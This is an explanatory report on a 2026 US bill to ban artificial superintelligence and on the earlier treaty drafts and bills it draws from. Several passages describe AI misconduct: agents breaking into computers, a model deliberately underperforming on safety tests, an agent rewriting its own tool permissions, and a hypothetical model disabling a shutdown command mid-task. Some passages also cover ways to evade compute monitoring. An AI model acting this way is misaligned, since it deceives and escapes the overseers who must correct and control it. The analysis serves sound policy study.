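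Aguirre added liability to discourage dangerous designs that stay under the caps. The law would treat developing and operating highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The developer would face strict liability, so a victim would not need to prove carelessness, and joint and several liability, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. *Keep the Future Human* also proposes personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. Ordinary liability law would still apply to models below a compute threshold, set at no more than a tenth of the caps, and to AI weaker than human experts.

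Courts can apply liability rules without a new inspectorate, but only after somebody has suffered harm. No court could compensate anyone for the loss of control that Aguirre fears most, so the caps have to prevent it. They would last until developers could guarantee that such systems were secure, a condition similar to the one in the 2025 Statement, which Aguirre's institute released seven months later.

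#### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2025 Statement's prohibition could work in practice. The draft agreement has fifteen articles, most modelled on arms-control treaties, and the United States and China would lead it.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who exceeded the draft's training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would never have to apply the definition.

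| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Smaller training runs | Above 10²² operations | Only with advance approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training below that level | Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above the capacity of 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

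The figures are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed with low-precision arithmetic, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The largest unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the level that needs approval, but reaching the prohibited level would be impractical. Sixteen of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same numbers.

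MIRI's top limit is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and some existing models were already above it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could continue to use those models but could not substantially retrain them. Aguirre's caps would have allowed larger models, whereas MIRI's would have kept general-purpose AI at about its 2025 level. The technical body administering the agreement could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

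Enforcing the limits would start with finding the chips. Each country would have 120 days to locate its chip clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would update its register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from their power use and physical size. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For these, governments would rely on sales records and informants. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features.

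Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras, measure power consumption, or re-run a declared task to see whether the result matched. They would have to be on site at first. The website for *Keep the Future Human* presents Aguirre's measures as possible with today's technology, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years. They had seen no significant progress since that estimate was published.

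The draft would also restrict research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training across unmonitored sites, and designing better AI chips. A research division would decide which of this work to prohibit and which only to control, and would leave researchers free to work on specific applications such as drug discovery. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

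Scher and colleagues consider restricting research feasible because few people do the critical work. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and note a common belief that only some hundreds are critical to frontier work. They also concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could abuse the power to track scientists. They respond to the worry about abuse by arguing that a race to superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. That argument is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

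An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. It could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Consensus is a weak point because either country could veto an inspection on its own soil. To compensate, the draft gives both governments all the data the technical body collects and protects their use of their own spying to verify compliance. If sanctions and other pressure failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that was building superintelligence, including sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

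The agreement would have no fixed end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its chip clusters and could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. The restrictions might be lifted once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades, though their plan ends with the safe introduction of superintelligence. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, also rejects the idea that humanity must either race ahead or give up AI for good. The AI Futures Project has since written a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

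### Where to draw the line

| Proposal | What it forbids | How violations come to light | Who enforces | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Five abilities and behaviours | Registration, tests and evidence from developers | National regulators, backed by audits and loss of market access | No end stated |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | To be negotiated | Safety audits and checks by an international body | National governments under a treaty | No end stated |
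| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, and AI that can escape | Licensing, with proof before a system runs | National authorities first, then international institutions | After at least 20 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training and running AI above compute caps | Licensing and controls built into chips | The US government and courts, then an international agency | When developers can guarantee security |
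| Scher and colleagues | Training above compute limits, and some research | Chip registers, inspections, spying and whistleblowers | The United States and China, and other members | When alignment and other risks are under control |

These plans use ability, dangerous traits or computing power to define what is banned, and most use more than one of these criteria. Sanders and Casar later included both superintelligence and a list of precursor characteristics in their bill.

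A ban could be defined by ability, covering AI that outperforms humans or could destroy them. This would target what people fear and leave alone large models that turn out to be harmless. But nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether the ban would cover it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on ability but gave up on them for this reason.

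Supporters can reply that the developer should bear this uncertainty, as in ControlAI's plan and the Beijing statement, so that a company may not build a system unless it can show that the system will stay below the line. This keeps the rule workable, but if reliable predictions do not exist, a strict regulator would have to refuse every big step forward, and the ban on superintelligence would in practice cover much weaker systems. A lenient regulator would be approving systems without knowing whether they would stay below the line.

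A ban could target dangerous traits that should appear before superintelligence does. Testers can look for these traits directly, for example by checking whether a model can escape a sealed environment or copy itself to another machine. But many of the traits are also useful. The skill that lets an AI break into a server also helps the server's owner find and fix the vulnerability, and AI that improves AI includes a good deal of ordinary programming assistance. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* argued that its ban on AI improving AI would stop few additional threats and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful.

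One of the plan's writers answered that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning AI that a developer obtains through mathematical optimisation rather than by writing the code. An engineer's hand-written tool for tuning a model would remain legal. The definition exempts a lot of conventional software, but today's language models are all found systems, and laboratories most want to use them for research. The commenter's objection therefore still applies where the ban matters most. ControlAI could fairly reply that the ban is meant to prevent this use of AI because it could lead to recursive self-improvement.

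One proposal was to limit **computing power**, because an inspector can count chips and estimate the size of a training run before it begins, without any theory of intelligence. The strongest objection is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. Another commenter on *A Narrow Path* called this the plan's primary weakness, because watching large data centres does little to stop better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model that took 10²⁴ operations in 2025 would fall to 10²², the most their draft allows without any oversight, in a little more than four years.

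Scher and colleagues propose lowering the limits as methods improve and restricting the research that improves them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. Aguirre's agency could lower his caps too. But if the limits kept falling, they would eventually cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor, so their plan depends heavily on the research ban. They expect intelligence agencies to spot large secret projects, but a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

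Compute limits on training also don't restrict models that already exist. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running those models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence, so they concentrated on training. They warned that checking what finished models are used for would be much harder, and that each more capable model developers trained before an agreement took effect would make it harder still.

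## What would the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act do?

The Act would permanently ban superintelligence and would also ban weaker systems that show any one of six dangerous traits. Once the pause on advanced AI ended, companies would need permission from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell very large models.

### From summary to bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Act on 3 September 2026 with only a press release and a one-page summary. They showed the bill to the Associated Press first, then introduced it on 23 September and released the full text with a section-by-section summary.

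The sponsors changed some provisions between the two dates and added detail to others. The table compares their one-page summary with descriptions of the bill in two news reports, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026).

| | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September |
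|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, defined by performance** | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| **Superintelligence, defined by danger** | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
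| **Systems under the pause** | "Advanced AI", with no threshold | Systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations |
| **End of the pause** | When a federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models | When the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |

### The ban on superintelligence

A system would count as superintelligence if it met either half of the definition. An AI would meet the first half if it outperformed humans at medicine, law, engineering and most other mental work, even if people still did a few things better.

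The second half concerns what a system could do to humanity, and a fairly narrow system could meet it. For example, the Act would ban an AI that was mediocre at law and accounting but could design a lethal virus, arrange for laboratories to make it and plan its release, even if the AI had never tried to do any of this.

In their September summary, Sanders and Casar also covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities. That would include a model whose developer had restricted some of its abilities in a way that a user could undo. Courts and regulators would have to decide what the terms in either version mean in practice, and people already disagree about how much existing AI they cover.

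The ban on superintelligence has no end date. It applies to building such a system as well as deploying it, so a company would violate the ban by building one even if no customer ever used it.

### The six precursor characteristics

The Act would also ban systems that are not superintelligent but show what the bill calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, quotes the text as defining this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill then lists six, and a system needs only one of them to be illegal. Press reports on the bill identify five:

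- **Automating AI research.** The system can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. This is the trait closest to recursive self-improvement, a term that appears once in the bill without a definition. A model that could choose its own experiments, run them and use the results to train a better model would have this trait.
- **Hacking.** The system can break into computers. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face in July.
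- **Help with weapons.** The system can provide "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Uplift is the help a person gets from an AI beyond what they could manage without it, for example when a model corrects the mistakes that would have ruined an amateur's attempt to grow a pathogen.
- **Deception.** The system can deceive humans. A model that deliberately did badly on a safety test, so that its developer would think it harmless, would be an example.
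- **Changing itself.** The system can modify its own functions. An agent that rewrote the software controlling which tools it may use would be doing this.

The sixth trait is probably the ability to resist being switched off. In the 3 September press release, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said the Act would ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", which none of the five traits above covers.

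Casar highlighted this part of the bill when he and Sanders spoke to reporters on 23 September. Their press release that day described several of the traits as things AI can already do. According to Reason, it said today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

#### What people could not do with such a system

Under the text that Reason cites, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows a precursor characteristic. Each verb reaches a different group of people:

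- **Developing** covers the laboratory that trains the system.
- **Possessing** covers anyone who holds a copy. A trained model is a set of files containing the numbers it learned, known as its weights, so a company that downloaded the weights from somebody else could break the law without having trained anything.
- **Funding** reaches investors and parent companies.
- **Deploying** means putting the system to use, "internally or externally". A laboratory could not keep a banned model for its own engineers.

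The rule on internal use would matter in cases like the one at OpenAI, where an unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. A law that covered only products on the market would not have covered that model.

### The pause on advanced AI

Besides its bans, the Act would pause work on "advanced" AI systems. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would therefore cover any system trained with that much computation or more, even if nobody had found anything dangerous in it.

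Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed with low-precision arithmetic, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. A thousand chips would need about four months. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 exceeded MIRI's proposed limit, but its training used only about a third of 10²⁵ operations. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" the technology might bring. A hospital could still train a small model to read X-rays during the pause.

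The pause would start immediately and last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Before then, Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to choose someone to run it, and that person would have to hire staff. Federal agencies also normally publish a draft of a new rule and collect public comments before they issue the final version, and the process often takes more than a year.

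Stan quotes a statement in which Sanders compared AI development to a race towards a cliff and said that you "hit the brakes" rather than slow down a little.

### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the new department would have Cabinet rank. Its head would sit alongside the secretaries of departments such as Energy and Transportation. Congress last created a Cabinet department in 2002, when it set up Homeland Security.

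An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The sponsors' summary describes its members as experts on AI and gives the board no power to make decisions. The department would write the rules, decide on applications and enforce the ban on superintelligence.

#### Permission to build and sell

Once the pause ended, a company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, even if it only sold models that another company had trained. National banks similarly need a charter from a federal regulator before they can open.

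A company with a charter would still have to follow the department's rules when building AI systems. According to Roll Call, those rules would require firms to submit plans before they develop a system and to get final approval before they release it to the public.

#### Monitoring, removal and destruction

Between those two decisions, the department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle", according to the sponsors' summary. For a large language model, those stages include the main training run, the later training that shapes how the model behaves, internal testing, and use by customers. Monitoring would have to continue after release because a model can still gain abilities then, for example when a customer connects it to new tools.

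If a system turned out to have a dangerous capability, the department would supervise the removal of that capability. The summary gives two examples, subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A developer would usually try to remove the capability by training the model further, then test whether it was gone.

The department would instead supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but the summary does not describe how. Deleting a model requires deleting every copy of its weights, including backups and copies held by other companies. This would not damage the chips that ran it.

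### Penalties

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", Cappelletti reported. In their 3 September announcement, the sponsors compared this penalty with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In American criminal law, people generally act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. For example, an executive might break the law recklessly by seeing test results that suggested a new model could hack into computers and telling staff to deploy it without investigating further.

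For companies, the sponsors' summary proposes the "corporate death penalty", an informal name for forcing a company to dissolve, which ends its legal existence. A US company normally exists under a corporate charter from a state, which is separate from the charter that the Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue. A company that lost only the department's charter could still exist and do other business.

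According to the summary, these penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans or the pause, so a company could be punished even if it failed to build a superintelligence. Circumvention might include splitting a large training run into several runs of under 10²⁵ operations each, then combining the results.

### Policy towards other countries

The Act would make it United States policy to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, the government would pursue this through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technologies abroad. The United States already applies them to advanced AI chips.

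The bill would require the new department to join the State Department in pursuing international agreements to ban superintelligence. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

### A company under the Act

A company that already sells a chatbot might plan to train a more capable successor with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold. The training would take about a month on 20,000 H100s running at the same speed as before.

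#### On the day of enactment

The company could not start training, and it would have nowhere to apply for permission because the department would not yet exist. If training had begun a week earlier, the company would presumably have to stop, since the pause covers work on advanced systems and takes effect immediately. Its managers could not tell investors when work would resume and could only follow how quickly the department was hiring staff and writing rules.

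The company could instead train a smaller model. If it used 8 × 10²⁴ operations, for example, it would be below the threshold and the pause would not cover it. The ban on precursor characteristics would still apply, because that ban depends on what a system can do. If the model proved able to help design a chemical weapon, the company could not lawfully keep it.

The company would have to check its existing models for the same reason. The pause on development would not in itself take the current chatbot off the market, but the ban on precursor characteristics also covers possessing and deploying a system. If the company's engineers also used an unreleased model to design and run most of their AI experiments, that model might well count as automating AI research, and keeping it from customers would not exempt it. An investor who kept funding the project could also be liable.

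#### After the department has issued its rules

The pause would now be over, and the company could revive its plan. It would need to go through these steps:

1. It applies to the department for a charter, which it needs both to build the new model and to sell it.
2. It submits a plan for the model before development begins. The department reviews the plan under its new rules.
3. It trains the model while the department monitors it for dangerous capabilities.
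4. It asks for final approval, and releases the model to the public only if the department agrees.

Suppose that in a test during the third step, engineers command the model to shut down in the middle of a task, and it disables the command so that it can finish. The company would have to remove this ability under the department's supervision before it could expect approval. If the ability is the sixth precursor characteristic, the company also could not use the model internally in the meantime.

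If the test instead showed that the model outperforms people in most domains, the department would supervise the model's destruction. The company's charter and approved plan would make no difference, because the department could not approve a superintelligence.

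## Which ideas did the bill take from earlier proposals and bills?

Sanders and Casar have credited few of their sources. When they announced the Act, they named two models for it, the AI companies' past promises to stop and the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Readers can infer other borrowings only by comparing the Act with earlier texts. Shared wording is good evidence of borrowing, because two offices rarely arrive at the same unusual phrase by accident. A shared idea is much weaker evidence, since by 2026, anyone drafting an AI bill would have thought of a regulator and some kind of licence.

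### Two bills to test advanced AI

In December 2024 Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616; U.S. Senate, 2024) with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days to review frontier models before their release. An under secretary with a national-security background would have run the office, and eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more.

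Romney and his colleagues worried mainly about people misusing AI. Their findings describe terrorists and hostile states using advanced models to cause widespread harm, and the office would mainly oversee chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would also report to Congress on "unforeseen challenges", which is almost the only category that would cover a developer losing control of an AI system.

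S. 5616 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order, if they were general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology or hacking. The senators apparently expected the threshold to become outdated, because their bill required the Commerce Department to recommend any needed changes at least every two years, based on what models could do.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, went further in September 2025 with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). They plainly worked from Romney's text or a common source. Both bills define deploying a system as acting to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it outside the developer's custody, and both count a person as a developer for "taking steps to initiate a training run".

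Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Expert teams would attack the systems as a sophisticated criminal might. A company that refused to take part could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

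The companies had to take the tests, but the ban on deployment applied only to developers that failed to cooperate. A developer that cooperated fully could have released a system even if its test results were alarming.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also addressed risks other than misuse. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, lists loss of control among the incidents the programme would study, along with "scheming behavior", such as an AI hiding its true capabilities. The Energy Department would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence. If that seemed likely, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering licensing, monitoring of computing hardware and, if necessary, a new agency. The testing programme would end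 after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department examine prevention, licensing and a new agency as options. Sanders and Casar skipped the study and put all three in the Act. The two bills also define superintelligence in strikingly similar terms, which is a stronger resemblance than the shared options.

### The definitions, phrase by phrase

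| | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | The Act, summary of 3 September | The Act, bill of 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present or potential ability** | Exhibits the traits, or can easily be modified to exhibit them | Exhibits the capabilities, or can easily be modified to exhibit them | Not mentioned in news reports |
| **Comparison with people** | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities | Exceeds human cognitive performance |
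| **Breadth** | Most domains or tasks, including decision-making and learning | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| **Autonomy** | Works alone for long periods, in open-ended settings, towards broad goals | Dropped | Dropped |
| **Self-modification** | Could change its own functions in ways that might plausibly evade human control | Dropped | Moved to the list of precursor characteristics |
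| **Danger** | Poses substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity through that self-modification | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| **How the parts combine** | A system must have every trait | Performance or danger is enough | Performance or danger is enough |

The wording in the first two rows is so similar that Sanders and Casar's one-page summary very probably drew on the Hawley–Blumenthal text. Few of AI researchers' many definitions of superintelligence include the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", and most require a superintelligence to exceed human ability rather than match it.

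In the bill of 23 September, the sponsors dropped "match", the word that had brought AGI into the definition. That moved the definition away from Hawley and Blumenthal's, but the sponsors also moved back towards it by replacing "a broad range" with "most", which Hawley and Blumenthal had used.

The bigger change, in the last row, is that performance alone makes an AI a superintelligence under the Act. An AI that was better than people at most desk work but could not pursue a long project alone would meet the Act's definition but not Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 definition. The 2025 definition also had much smaller consequences, since it only determined what the Energy Department would study, while the Act's definition determines what is banned and punishable by prison.

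Sanders and Casar kept self-modification as a trait but defined it more broadly. In 2025, self-modification counted only if it might plausibly help an AI evade human control. Roll Call describes the Act's version as the capacity of a system to modify its own functions, and does not mention evading control.

The half of the definition about danger probably comes from a different source. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 defines superintelligence by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The Act's summary has the same structure but refers to "disempowerment", and the sponsors had added destruction by 23 September. The similar wording suggests that someone involved in the bill had read MIRI's draft, though the phrase is short and the idea is common among people who worry about AI takeover.

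### From data centres to a ban

The clearest link to the open letters is an earlier bill by Sanders. In March 2026, more than five months before he announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, he introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214. Its findings quote the 2023 pause letter at length. They also quote the 2025 Statement's central demand, to prohibit superintelligence, and attribute it to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders.

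He did not act on it in March. S. 4214 would have stopped companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, and had the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

The moratorium would have slowed the growth of the industry's computing power without forbidding any particular system. Companies could have kept using their existing data centres. A 20-megawatt site can run well over 10,000 H100s, enough to train a model past the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within about a month. Under the moratorium, a laboratory with one such site could still have trained the models that Sanders now wants to pause.

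Superintelligence was also a fairly small part of Sanders's case. The findings open with ten warnings from business leaders and scientists. Six are about AI replacing workers, and only Hinton's gives a probability of human extinction, a "10 to 20 percent chance". In a Senate speech a month earlier (Congressional Record, 2026), Sanders had introduced AI and robotics as "the most profound technological revolution in world history".

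The conditions for ending the moratorium had the same broad scope. Congress would first have to pass laws under which:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of the communities around them.

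Congress would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, and a senator who disliked data centres for any of these reasons could stop it from doing so, even if everyone agreed that the AI was safe.

Sanders addressed the economic demands in a separate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he published in June. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), the bill would impose a 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. Reason, which opposed this bill too, said it would also create a new regulatory regime for the technology industry.

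By September, the sponsors' description of the pause no longer included the demands about wages, electricity and community consent. It kept only the first condition from March, federal approval before release, and Sanders and Casar designed a department around it. The March version gave Congress the power to end the pause, but under the Act the pause ends once the department has its staff and rules.

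The idea of using export controls also came from an earlier bill, S. 4214, which would have banned exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those Sanders wanted for the United States. Probably no country had such laws, so at first this would have been close to a worldwide ban on selling AI chips. The Act's summary lists export controls as one of several tools for preventing superintelligence abroad, but includes no automatic ban.

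Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. In the first half of 2026, he worked on measures targeting the AI industry's buildings and profits. He turned to the AI systems themselves only after the summer's break-ins.

### The companies' own promises

The sponsors say openly that they took one idea from the companies they want to regulate. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the Act "holds these frontier labs to their words" and quotes three promises:

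| Company | Year | What it said it would do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | If the technology outpaced the company's safeguards |
| Meta | 2025 | "stop development" | If its technology passed the point at which it could operate safely, and safeguards were not in place |
| OpenAI | 2025 | "halt further development" | On the same condition |

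These come from the companies' voluntary safety frameworks, which Casar criticised when he introduced the bill. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

The pause can reasonably be traced to the companies' promises, since they had agreed in writing that a developer should sometimes stop. But they promised to stop only if their safeguards fell short, and they kept the right to decide when that had happened. The Act's pause would begin at once for every developer above the threshold, including those with excellent safeguards.

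Sanders and Casar are right that the companies endorsed stopping in principle, but the permanent ban has no basis in the companies' promises. None of the three quotations commits a company never to build superintelligence, and a developer could keep its word and still build one after putting adequate safeguards in place.

The frameworks may also have influenced the list of precursor characteristics, although the sponsors do not say so. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI. All three are on the Act's list, and OpenAI had already been testing for them for more than a year. The Act would make it illegal to keep a model with such an ability, whereas OpenAI treats the ability as a reason for stronger safeguards and, in the most extreme cases, for halting development.

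### Where did the precursor list come from?

Press reports describe five of the traits on the bill's list, and all five have counterparts in the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024. The scientists' red line on self-improvement covers two of them, automating AI research and an AI changing itself. Weapons, cyberattacks and deception each had a separate red line. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing plan also overlaps with the list, because they wanted the energy secretary to report on weaponisation, scheming and "automated AI development capabilities". The secretary would also have reported on self-replication, which press reports do not mention among the bill's traits.

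So the traits were already widely used by 2026, but the label "precursor" is more distinctive. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence in Britain, "monitor and restrict the precursors" to it, and start British efforts to lead negotiations on an international agreement. The Act also combines a domestic ban, restrictions on precursors and a duty to seek a treaty.

The dates also suggest that the Act may have taken the word "precursor" from ControlAI's British draft. Sanders and Casar did not use the word in their announcement or summary of 3 September, although they mentioned systems with dangerous abilities. ControlAI published its draft on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The word appeared in the Act on 23 September.

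This is limited evidence of influence, because sixteen days is a short time to redesign a bill and the American drafters may have chosen the word long before they published it. The ban and the treaty policy were in their summary before ControlAI's draft came out. Influence could also have run from Washington to London, or both drafts could draw on ControlAI's earlier plan, which had proposed banning AI that improves AI or escapes its environment. ControlAI's draft bill for the United States makes a connection more plausible but does not establish one.

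#### Who helped to write it?

ControlAI openly acknowledges that it drafted the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and it said that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, would propose it. Pinsent Masons mentions the Sanders bill right after reporting ControlAI's work with legislators in other countries. That order is not evidence that ControlAI worked on the Act, though it may lead readers to connect the two.

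Sanders and Casar have made no comparable disclosure. They thank no outside adviser in their September announcement, and neither Roll Call nor Cappelletti names one. Cappelletti does name employees of AI companies who support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. But their support doesn't show that they helped write it, and none of them mentions doing so in the statements Cappelletti quotes.

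The headline of *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026), on the conservative site Townhall, implies that the draft came from outside Sanders's office. This is at most a claim to investigate, since it comes from a hostile outlet and appeared eight days before the sponsors released the full text. There is good evidence so far about which documents the drafters read, but very little about whom they talked to.

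### The origins of each part

In the table, "acknowledged" means that a sponsor has cited the predecessor, either when announcing the Act or in S. 4214.

| Part of the Act | Closest predecessor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | The 2025 Statement | Acknowledged in March 2026, when Sanders quoted it in S. 4214 |
| Definition by performance | S. 2938, from Hawley and Blumenthal | Matching wording |
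| Definition by danger | MIRI's draft treaty | Close wording |
| Precursor list | ControlAI's British draft for the label, the Beijing red lines for the traits | One matching word, similar contents |
| Pause | The 2023 pause letter and the companies' promises | Acknowledged |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations | The European Union's AI Act | Same number, different purpose |
| Charter | The licences in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | Similar |
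| Approval before release | S. 4214 | Sanders's own earlier demand |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | The review office in S. 5616 | Similar |
| Treaty policy | The plans of MIRI and ControlAI, with export controls from S. 4214 | Similar, apart from Sanders's own export controls |
| Penalties | Existing law on nuclear weapons | Acknowledged |

The bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations probably didn't come from Biden's order or S. 5616, which both used 10²⁶. The European Union's AI Act does use 10²⁵. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. Sanders and Casar may have taken the number from there, or they may have wanted to cover more models. Their bill would make developers stop work at the threshold, whereas the EU law gives them extra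 duties.

The charter and the department have so many possible sources that there is probably no point in looking for a single one. ControlAI and Aguirre both wanted licences for advanced AI, Romney wanted a review office, and Hawley and Blumenthal wanted advice on whether to create an agency. A drafter could also have borrowed the same arrangement from banking or medicine without reading any of these proposals.

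### What appears to be new

The Act covers people whom the earlier plans mostly did not. S. 5616 and S. 2938 both define deployment as giving someone outside the company access to a system, so a laboratory could have used a dangerous model internally without deploying it. Sanders and Casar also covered internal use and anyone who possesses or funds a system with a precursor characteristic. MIRI's treaty is stricter than the Act in most ways, but it would have let people keep using existing models. Under the Act, keeping an existing model could be a crime if it had even one precursor characteristic.

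The department's Cabinet rank is also new. Romney would have put his office inside the Commerce Department, and Hawley and Blumenthal would have put their testing programme inside the Energy Department. A Cabinet department would have its own secretary and budget, and would not have to compete for attention with trade promotion or nuclear laboratories. It would also take longer to set up, and that delay matters more under this bill than it would have under Romney's proposal, because the pause lasts until the department is ready.

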